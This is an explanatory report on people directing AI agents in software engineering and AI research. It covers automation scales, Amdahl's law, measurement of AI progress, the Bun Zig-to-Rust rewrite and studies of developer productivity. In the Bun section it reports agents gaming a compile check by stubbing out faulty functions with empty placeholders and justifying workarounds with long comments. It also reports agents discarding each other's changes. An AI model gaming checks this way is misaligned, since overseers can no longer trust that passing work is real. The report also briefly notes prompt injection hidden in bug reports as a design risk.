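# Humans as managers of AI systems that develop AI: who does what in software and research

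## From doing the work to directing it: what a reader needs to know first

In software engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) research, people increasingly set goals for AI systems and judge the results, while the systems write the code and run the experiments. This change sped up in 2025. It matters most at the companies that build AI, because their systems now help develop the next generation of systems. Better models may speed up the research, which may in turn produce better models sooner. People disagree about how strong this loop already is, partly because they use "faster" to refer to several different quantities.

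### Agents and the two pipelines

An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, for example to run code or edit files. A chatbot may use the same underlying model, but it relies on a person to carry the work from one step to the next. If asked to fix a bug, a chatbot returns text that a person pastes into the program and runs, then the person reports any error back to it. An agent given the same request opens the files, makes a change, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail.

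Those steps form a development pipeline, the chain from an idea to released software or a trained model. Suppose a shop wants to let customers download their invoices. Someone specifies what the file should contain and who may see it. Someone then writes and tests the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. A colleague reviews the change before merging (accepting) it, and the team then releases the new version.

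AI research has a longer chain of steps. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified picture of the process that this research tries to improve. Developers build a large computer, use it to train a model on a huge body of data, and then apply further techniques to draw out the model's abilities. A researcher might choose to study whether a cheaper mix of training data gives an equally good model. She designs a comparison between two small models, builds the training code, and runs both trainings on specialised chips. She then analyses whether the difference exceeds the noise and decides whether to try the new mix at full scale. The building step is itself a small software pipeline. Better coding agents affect research so directly because software engineering makes up a large part of it, as *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* points out.

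*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how this work moved from people to AI within the company. The table is an interpretation of that account, which gives broad periods rather than the exact year of each handover.

| Step | 2023 | 2025 | Now (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: specify | People | People | People set the goal, agents find much of the method |
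| Software: write and test | People, with snippets from chatbots | Agents write and edit files under direction | Agents, for hours at a time, some directing other agents |
| Software: review and release | People | People | An AI reviewer checks changes, people supervise and approve |
| Research: choose a question | People | People | People |
| Research: design | People | People, with AI help | People and agents |
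| Research: build and run | People, with snippets from chatbots | People and agents | Mostly agents |
| Research: analyse and decide | People | People, with AI help | Agents evaluate, people judge which results to trust |

In both software and research, agents now do the middle steps, while people do the first and last. Anthropic compares this to the stages of a career. A new employee fixes a button that someone else reported broken, an experienced one is given a goal and works out the approach, and a senior one decides which problems deserve attention. On this account, Claude has reached the second stage. People still contribute mostly research taste, the judgment of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

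All of this is a company's description of itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### Six levels of automation

"Mostly agents" is too loose a phrase to measure anything with. The research organisation Epoch AI has proposed a finer scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its tasks for a computer scientist are so broad ("analyze problems", in effect) that they reveal little about AI research, so Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. It rates each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic has adopted the scale, with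 levels labelled AL0 to AL5. A family planning a holiday can illustrate them:

- AL0: AI adds nothing. The family books by telephone, with a guidebook on the table.
- AL1: AI is occasionally convenient, but the work goes on as before. A parent asks a chatbot about the weather in Lisbon in May.
- AL2: AI assists and saves real time on parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything. The chatbot drafts a day-by-day plan, which the parent rewrites before making each booking.
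- AL3: AI collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction. It compares flights, then hotels, each on instruction. The parent picks, and notices that the flight lands after the hotel desk closes.
- AL4: AI leads, completing most of the task from a broad request. The parent asks for a warm week under a certain price, receives a full itinerary, changes one hotel and approves the payment.
- AL5: AI works autonomously, with little or no human involvement. It sees the school holidays coming, then plans and books the trip, and the family learns of it when the tickets arrive.

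A worker becomes a manager in the step from AL3 to AL4. At AL3, a person still joins the pieces together and so has to understand each one. At AL4, the person's job is supervision, which means directing and checking an agent's work on a given task, and they can approve a result without knowing how the agent produced it. Anthropic's self-reported figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development refers to AL4.

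Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. A more serious problem is that its list describes how people do research now. AI systems might not need some of those tasks, such as writing a memo for colleagues, and might need others that nobody has listed. The share of tasks at a given level also doesn't measure how much time anyone saves, since a ten-minute task and a month-long one can each count as one entry.

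### Why a faster step is not a faster whole

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, connects the time saved on one part of a job to the time saved on all of it. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let AI speed up a share p of it by a factor of s. The untouched part still takes 1 − p. The faster part now takes p/s. Divide the old total by the new one:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

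If a ten-day project consists of eight days of coding and two of review, agents that code ten times faster cut the coding to 0.8 days. Review still takes two days, so the project takes 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. If agents code a hundred times faster, the project takes 2.08 days, a speed-up of 4.8. Even instant coding would leave the two days of review, so the speed-up can't exceed 5.

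Review took a fifth of the original project and takes about 71% of the shortened one. It has become the bottleneck, the slowest step or scarcest input, which limits the speed of the whole process. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as more code moved through the company.

The formula also assumes that the work agents don't speed up stays the same size, which is doubtful here. If agents produce more code, or code that is harder to follow, review may grow from two days to three, which would reduce the overall gain from 3.6 to 2.6. An organisation can counter this by automating some of the review, which raises p.

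Anthropic argues that the acceleration would compound even if its models lacked good research taste, because setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5%, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 20 times. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that choosing and judging will stay at 5% of the work when there are twenty times as many results to judge. It also leaves out compute, the chips and chip time that experiments use. A training run that needs three days on the available chips still takes three days if an agent writes its code in a minute.

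### How researchers put models on one scale

Benchmarks measure the models themselves, but they eventually stop distinguishing good models from better ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, and the best models score near the top within months or years of its release. Researchers have two main ways to build a scale that lasts longer.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR first times skilled people on a range of tasks. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says the original set ran from snippets of software work lasting a second to research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. Each model then attempts each task about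 eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, calculated the same way.

A hypothetical model that succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of two hours. The curve through those two points puts its success rate on eight-hour tasks at about 23% and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The 80% horizon, or one for an even higher success rate, is the better guide for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

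A time horizon is measured in hours of human labour. It is often misread as the length of time an AI can work independently, but METR (2026) points out that the model may need far fewer or more hours than a human. Anthropic's essay blurs this distinction when it describes a model that "could work for" at least 16 hours. The estimates are also rough at the top of the range, where a model solves most of the hardest tasks and too few harder ones remain to show the upper limit of its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that for one model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee adds that the tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much office work.

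A capability index takes the other route and combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Nobody knows C, D or α in advance. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the scores already on record, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that have taken several benchmarks tie the easy and hard ones together, so two models can be compared even if they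 never sat the same test. The scale has no natural zero, and Ho and colleagues placed it at the difficulty of one old benchmark.

On that scale GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For an invented benchmark with difficulty 1.65 and α = 2, the formula predicts scores of about 48% and 88%. Ho and colleagues also found that capability tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). Each gain of roughly 0.19 points on the index therefore corresponds to a doubling of the horizon.

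The index depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI. *Epoch AI*, an outside reference entry, reports that the AECI draws mostly on internal benchmarks and that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

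### Output, uplift and acceleration

Three claims of the form "AI makes us x times faster" circulate about Anthropic, and each has a different comparison underneath.

Anthropic says its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only the volume of output.

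Uplift is a person's or team's output with AI divided by what it would have been without AI. Nobody can observe what the output would have been without AI, so companies ask their staff to estimate uplift. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was about 4 for the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* refers to research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

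Acceleration is the current rate of improvement in AI capability divided by an earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Users of the company's strongest internal model guessed an uplift of around 12. METR treated these guesses, which users made with little effort, as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also said that individual gains do not amount to acceleration of the whole company.

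Uplift and acceleration would differ even if both were measured perfectly. Suppose that in both 2025 and 2026, a laboratory's staff get twice as much done with AI as they would without it. Uplift is 2 in both years. If nothing else changes, the models improve equally fast in both years, so acceleration is 1, meaning that progress has not sped up. Acceleration can also occur without uplift if the laboratory starts adding chips more quickly. Research labour is only one input to progress, and *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* cautions that an effect as useful as having every employee work five times faster need not make research go five times faster.

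### Recursive self-improvement, partial and full

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and develop their own more capable successors. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. In its full form, an AI system would identify what to improve, then develop, test and deploy the improvement with no human taking part. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level AL5 this way. Anthropic says it has not reached that level in any of the research work it measured.

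In the partial form, AI does much of the development and contributes more with each generation of models, but people still set research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks the industry is probably heading toward this form. METR found a version of it inside the company in autumn 2026, when AI mainly assisted researchers who remained in control. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

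Amdahl's law shows why the distinction between partial and full automation matters. As long as people choose the questions and judge the answers, their working speed limits the whole process. Without them, the main limit is compute, along with how quickly the systems find ways to use it better. But partial automation can still speed up the work considerably. If people's share of the work falls from 20% to 5%, the maximum speedup rises from 5 times to 20 times with humans still in charge. METR has criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

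## One engineer and about fifty agent workflows: rewriting Bun in Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It comes with a package manager, a test runner and several other tools, and developers download it over 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into another programming language, Rust. The job took 11 days, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising.

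*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the fullest account, but Sumner isn't a neutral witness. He and his team work at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and whose coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. He also used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. The code is public, though, and several outsiders have checked parts of his account.

### What Sumner specified

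The rewrite was meant to reduce memory bugs. A program has to give back each piece of memory it uses exactly once. If it never does, that memory stays unavailable, which is called a leak. If it gives the memory back twice, or uses it afterwards, it may crash. Zig leaves this clean-up to the programmer, and Bun's developers kept making mistakes because they had to combine manual clean-up with JavaScript's automatic clean-up. Rust does most of the clean-up automatically, and its compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) rejects most code that would use memory after giving it back.

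Sumner had ruled out a rewrite by hand because he estimated it would take a small team a year, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime. He then gave himself a week to see whether the new model could do it, though at first he didn't expect it to work. On 5 May he was still playing down talk of a switch, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, but he merged the rewrite nine days later.

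Before the agents wrote any code, he decided to port everything at once, because a piecemeal port needs temporary code to connect the Zig and Rust parts. He also decided that they would translate literally and leave the tidying for later, so that anyone who knew the Zig version could find their way around the Rust one.

He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. The guide is 600 lines long, according to Gergely's article *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, published in a newsletter for software engineers. One rule bans several popular Rust libraries because Bun already has its own code for what they do. Agents also went through every field of every data structure and recorded how long its memory had to stay valid. Rust needs that information in the code, whereas in Zig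 programmers had to keep track of much of it themselves.

### How the agents divided the work

Sumner ran about 50 workflows. Each was a scripted loop that handed out tasks to copies of Claude and passed on the results. In the basic loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, because Sumner thinks a Claude that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted, as a human author would be. In one case the reviewers caught code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice.

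| Stage | What the agents did | What decided that it was done |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Wrote the porting guide and the memory list | Agent reviewers, then Sumner's own reading |
| Trial | Translated 3 files | Two reviewers compared each file with the Zig original |
| Translation | Translated all 1,448 files | Two reviewers per change; none of the code worked yet |
| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 errors | The compiler reported no more |
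| First run | Got Bun's commands to start | Each command ran without crashing |
| Local tests | Fixed failing test files, about 100 at a time | Each test file passed |
| Full tests | Fixed failures on six platforms | Every test passed on all six |

Sumner intervened mostly when a loop went wrong. Two minutes into the full translation, the agents were disrupting each other's work. They were all sharing one copy of the code. One agent ran a command that set aside all unsaved changes, another brought them back, and a third ran a command that discards them. Sumner had Claude add a ban on such commands to the instructions. He later had 64 agents working at a time, 16 on each of four copies of the code.

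When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, some did so by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner preferred to fix the process that produced the bad code rather than repair the code by hand, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both habits stopped within a few hours.

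Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May everything passed. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself, and merged a change of just over a million lines. He had read "a lot of the code", as he puts it, but not all of it. Much of his review was checking that the reviewing agents caught what they should. On Epoch AI's scale this looks like AL4, at least for the translation.

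### What it cost, and what broke

At Anthropic's public prices, the work cost around $165,000, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. Gergely points out that Anthropic sells access to its models at a margin, so it will have paid less. But Lockwood (2026) notes in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the figure doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He also says that Bun would never have paid for that, so the real alternative was no rewrite.

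Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, one line both carried out a step and checked that it had succeeded. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust drops the equivalent from the version that users receive, so a live-reload feature broke for users while still working for developers. In another case, an agent replaced a much larger number with a placeholder of 64, which was meant to be changed at a later stage. That cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit.

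These errors got past a test suite that makes over a million separate checks. Zig's creator had doubts about that suite from the start. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks how tests that let so many bugs through in the Zig code could be good enough to vouch for a million lines of "unreviewed" Rust. (Kelley isn't neutral either. His foundation and Bun had fallen out, and Bun's donations of $60,000 a year had stopped.)

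He's right that a program can pass its tests and still have bugs, since the tests show only that the new program does what the old one did in the cases they cover. Sumner's claim that Bun is now more stable rests mainly on Rust's compiler and automatic clean-up, but about 4% of the code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees. Still, "unreviewed" seems too strong unless only human review counts.

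Kelley also argues that much of the improvement had little to do with Rust. Bun's program file shrank by about 20% on Linux and Windows, but Sumner himself attributes the initial reduction largely to the team's overuse of one Zig feature. The rest came partly from separate engineering work. The team could probably have achieved some of this reduction without a rewrite.

Critics cited by Techzine say someone changed some tests so the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the team skipped or deleted none, which doesn't rule out edits. Some edits would be legitimate. For example, one test expected Bun to give up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and it failed because the Rust version used less memory and could read the file. Because the tests are the main evidence for the rewrite, it matters a great deal whether all the edits were legitimate, and the total number of passes can't show that.

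The rewrite was merged after 11 days, but most users had to wait much longer for a release. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of the program. Prisma, a company that runs customers' apps on Bun, put the preview version into production because the old one could hang after a machine had been paused. On 27 July, Lockwood counted 11 weeks without a stable release, the longest gap since at least 2022. He also found that open pull requests from Bun's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, which suggests that review had become a bottleneck.

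The stable version arrived on 20 August, 98 days after the merge (Willison, 2026). It also contained many new features, so the port can't account for the whole delay. Still, the 11 days measure only how long the code took to write and pass its tests.

### Why a port suits this method

An agent translating Bun could look in the original Zig file to see what a function should do, and its finished work could be checked automatically. Few software projects begin with both advantages. It also helped that Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and check Bun's behavior from the outside, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. A team whose tests are in the language it wants to leave would have to port the tests too, and wouldn't know whether the agents had made mistakes in them.

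Gergely thinks others can do the same if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and the willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. He quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who calls the price "an incredible deal" and thinks the rewrite confirms that Fable does best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success. The engineer's experience mattered here, because Sumner had built the first version of Bun largely by porting another program by hand, so he knew that porting everything at once would work better.

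### New software has no old version to copy

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI project that is harder to check. A team started with an empty folder in late August 2025 and built an internal product in which people wrote none of the code. After five months it had about a million lines and some 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI staff had used it. Lopopolo puts the rate at 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, which fits a team that grew from three engineers to seven. He estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken ten times as long.

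This is a supplier's account of its own tool, Codex. Unlike with Bun, outsiders can't inspect the code, and the "tenth" is an estimate with nothing to compare it against. The account is useful because so much of it deals with things that went badly.

Progress was slow at first because, according to Lopopolo, the team had specified too little. Agents could use only what was written down in the project, so they couldn't use a design decision that the engineers had reached in a chat thread. The team tried one big instruction manual, but it took up room the agents needed for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a contents page of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents. They also wrote strict rules about which parts of the program could depend on which, and enforced them with automatic checks.

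Human testing then became the bottleneck, so the engineers let agents operate the product in a browser and read its logs. Agents could then check for themselves whether they had met a requirement such as "make it start in under 800 milliseconds". Agents also copied bad patterns already in the code, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team later wrote its preferences down as principles, and other agents now look for violations and propose fixes.

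Sumner started with a definition of correct behaviour, but the OpenAI team had to keep defining it as the work went on. The team's members decide what to build next, turn users' complaints into conditions that the agents' work must meet, and judge the result. No person has to read a pull request before it is merged. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether software built this way will stay coherent over several years.

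Amazon Web Services (AWS) goes further with Kiro Crew, an open-source project named after its Kiro coding tool. inside-it.ch, a Swiss technology news site, describes how it works. Anyone can report a bug. An agent labels the report, and because this agent has no tools, it can't carry out malicious instructions hidden in the text. A separate process decides whether a coding agent should write a fix. The fix then goes through automatic tests and several AI reviewers, which run on different models so that they don't all miss the same things. Together they produce one verdict, red or green. If it's red, the fix goes back to the coding agent. If it's green, the pipeline merges simple changes by itself, and a person decides on the rest.

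By the Kiro team's own count, three full-time developers merged 1,000 pull requests in one week, or about 67 per developer per working day. That is one every seven minutes, so the developers can't have read them all, and they gave up trying in less than a day. They now spend about a fifth of their time on the checking system. The rate is 19 times OpenAI's, but pull requests vary so much in size that the comparison shows little about productivity. The Kiro figures are a supplier's claims, reported second hand, so they deserve less weight than Lopopolo's.

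The Kiro team also found that repeated reviews can produce unnecessary code, a problem that better reviewers might make worse. One reviewer points out a rare case, the coding agent adds a safeguard, and the next reviewer finds a rare case in the safeguard. After five rounds, ten lines have turned into a small system that nobody needs. Every comment may have been correct, but someone still has to say that the problem isn't worth that much code.

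### Does organising the agents stay a human job?

Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, used to expect that people would have to design teams of agents much as they design companies. In October 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he had been wrong. His main example is OpenAI's claimed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Thousands of agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. People set the goals and changed the direction of the work once, and the agents did most of the organising. He sees the same thing on a small scale in Codex, which created three agents by itself when he asked for post ideas and thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

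Mollick attributes much of management to human limitations. People have their own careers to think about, keep information to themselves and communicate slowly. He says agents have much less of this trouble with one another but can still act against the wishes of the people who start them.

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, seems to take the other side. *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates* (Osmani, 2026) argues what its title says, and its subtitle asks for a factory "that still has an owner". *Harness Engineering*, a response on the programmer Martin Fowler's website to Lopopolo's post, similarly argues that a good set-up should direct human input to where it matters most, and needn't aim to eliminate it.

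Sumner's interventions suggest that both can be right. When he stopped the agents from overwriting each other's work, he was organising them, which is the sort of job Mollick now expects models to do for themselves. The agents that left empty placeholders were coordinating well enough and had done what he literally asked, but someone had to notice that it wasn't what he meant. Once he had put that into a rule, the reviewing agents could enforce it without him, which is a fair example of judgment moving to another point in the process.

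Osmani's title could still prove too comforting. At OpenAI, judgment moved from writing code to testing it, and then the team automated much of the testing too. Judgment could keep relocating until little of it is left. On the other hand, Mollick's best example is a mathematical problem, where, as with Bun, everyone agrees on what counts as a solution. He says he doesn't know how well self-organising agents will handle the long, unglamorous work that takes up most of an organisation's time. Maintaining a million lines of code for ten years is that kind of work, and no agent-written product is old enough yet to show whether it can be done without people who understand the code.

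## A firm that asked its developers to double their output

Bun had one unusually experienced engineer, and the OpenAI product had a small team that had chosen to work through agents. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked everyone who built its products to make a similar change. An email set the goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows the results until April 2026.

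The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. It gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis. The 802 developers are those who appear in the records for the 28 months starting in January 2024, so some may have left before the email arrived. They opened 196,212 pull requests. They mostly used Cursor and later Claude Code as coding tools, and the company did not limit anyone's spending on them.

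### How much of the doubling came from AI

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output 2.3-fold, so turnover doesn't explain the rise. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes idle months, rose 2.31-fold.

It's harder to tell how much of this AI caused. The developers who took up the tools early were already more productive than their colleagues, so a comparison of users with non-users would flatter the tools. He and colleagues instead compared each developer with their own earlier output, counting from the month that person first used AI. Developers who never adopted a tool served as a guide to what would have happened anyway. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. Its simplest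 version here is

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + β₁ × (uses AI this month) + β₂ × (after the mandate) + noise

Because output is measured as a logarithm, a β₁ of 0.354 means that AI multiplies output by e^0.354, or about 1.42. A stricter version removes anything that affected the whole company in a given month and adds a term for how much AI-written code each developer has accumulated. In this version, AI multiplies output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use, which the researchers take as their main estimate.

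The difference between 2.09 and 1.46 is the part of the rise that all developers shared. Some of it may still be due to AI, since better models reached everyone at about the same time. The comparison group also included AI users, since 36 of its 113 members had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. But two estimators that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted give gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. AI probably raised output, but the study isn't precise enough to support a single multiplier.

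The gain also took time, reaching about 1.5 times after three months of use and 2 times after nine. The mandate seems to have done little beyond getting people to start.

He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this invites developers to split their work into smaller pieces. New features per developer rose 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests in the same model. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the total gain. These checks make gaming of the target unlikely, but they don't establish that the code was worth writing. Longer pull requests may contain wordier code, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old bugs or bugs that the agents had introduced.

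Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure comes to roughly $19 per pull request, excluding salaries.

He and colleagues describe their result as an upper envelope, meaning it is closer to the best a company could expect than to what a typical one gets. The company is young, keen on AI and unusually generous with its budget, and much of its code is recent. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories (separate bodies of code) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. DX, a vendor of developer data, tracked 40 companies from November 2024 to February 2026 and found a gain of about 10%.

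### Who checked the extra code

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

In the paper, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share in which a person wrote a review comment fell proportionally more, from 39% to 21%. A column in iProUP, a Spanish-language business site, compares the rise in automated review with this narrower measure, which it calls human review. All these percentages are shares of the pull requests opened from developers' accounts, including those their agents wrote, and exclude those from automated accounts. The last column of the table gives rough numbers, calculated by multiplying the shares by the growth in volume.

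| Pull requests with | Before the mandate | By April 2026 | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | about 2.4 times |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% | about 1.7 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | about 9 times |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% | about 14 times |

So people were reviewing more code than before, but the amount of code had grown much more. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Some of these silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it's hard to believe that most did when the load had doubled.

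Pull requests that got a written human comment still took longer to merge in 2026 than before the surge, even though waiting times had fallen overall. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit (a saved bundle of changes) to merge, and this figure then came down. Among those with a written human comment, the same measure rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests got such a comment.

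He and colleagues report that the rates of merges and reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) stayed about flat, though the merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%. Merges are also weaker evidence of quality when the reviewer is often another AI. The revert rate is better evidence, because careless approvals should lead to more reverts. Reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features.

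This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show whether the code will be harder to maintain in two years, and the researchers had no data on outages or other incidents. According to iProUP, the developer analytics vendor Faros AI found 243% more incidents per pull request after steep rises in AI use, but only 14.5% more where adoption was mature. Because these figures are so far apart and come secondhand from a vendor, they are a reason to look for incidents but not a reliable measure of how many there are.

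### Does the code reach anyone?

After a pull request is merged, more steps remain before people use the product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed these later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers from the same period might have been using AI privately.

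They considered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take a task away and return with a finished pull request. For developers who adopted all three, the effect shrank at each step towards a release:

- lines of code: 17.3 times as many
- files changed: 3.9 times
- commits: 2.8 times
- pull requests: 2.5 times
- projects worked on: 1.5 times
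- releases: 1.3 times

The commit figure is the source of the claim that AI raises coding activity by 180%. Releases rose by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though the increase varies a lot between marketplaces. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of them, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. Many of the apps may not be very good, or users may need longer to find them. The data can't separate these explanations.

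The GitHub data cover public projects, and neither they nor the app store data include software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, which is what the company with the mandate does. The adopters had started using the tools by December 2025, so the results provide little evidence about agents released since then.

### What the 36% figure can and can't tell us

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog post that shares the paper's title, suggests translating its results into Amdahl's law. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times more frequent, then

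1.3 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/2.8)

which gives p ≈ 0.36. Coding would be about 36% of the work of releasing software. Even if it took no time at all, releases could rise to only 1.56 times their old rate.

The 2.8 is a count of commits, and developers can make more commits without working faster. If we use pull requests instead, p is 38%, and with lines of code it is 24%. Releases vary in size too, and the estimate covers only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption. The formula also leaves out any growth in review.

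Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model. Suppose one stage produces A times as much as before while human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily plentiful code can make up for scarce human effort. When σ is close to zero, extra code can't make up for scarce effort at all. When σ is 0.5, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which means a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law assumes.

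With σ at 0.25, putting 2.8 and 1.3 into the formula gives a θ of about 57%, and unlimited code would then raise releases to only 1.33 times the old rate. Better coding agents could therefore raise the gain in releases from 30% to 56% on the first reading, but only to 33% on the second.

The estimate of 0.25 draws on the pattern across all six stages, which favours the second reading, though treating several stages as one step is crude. Both limits also assume that people keep doing the later work as they do now. An agent that reviews code or prepares releases removes some of that work, and in the researchers' model a given gain is worth more the closer it is to the final product. The company with the mandate had already removed some of the later work by automating most of its review.

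### Is review a bottleneck elsewhere?

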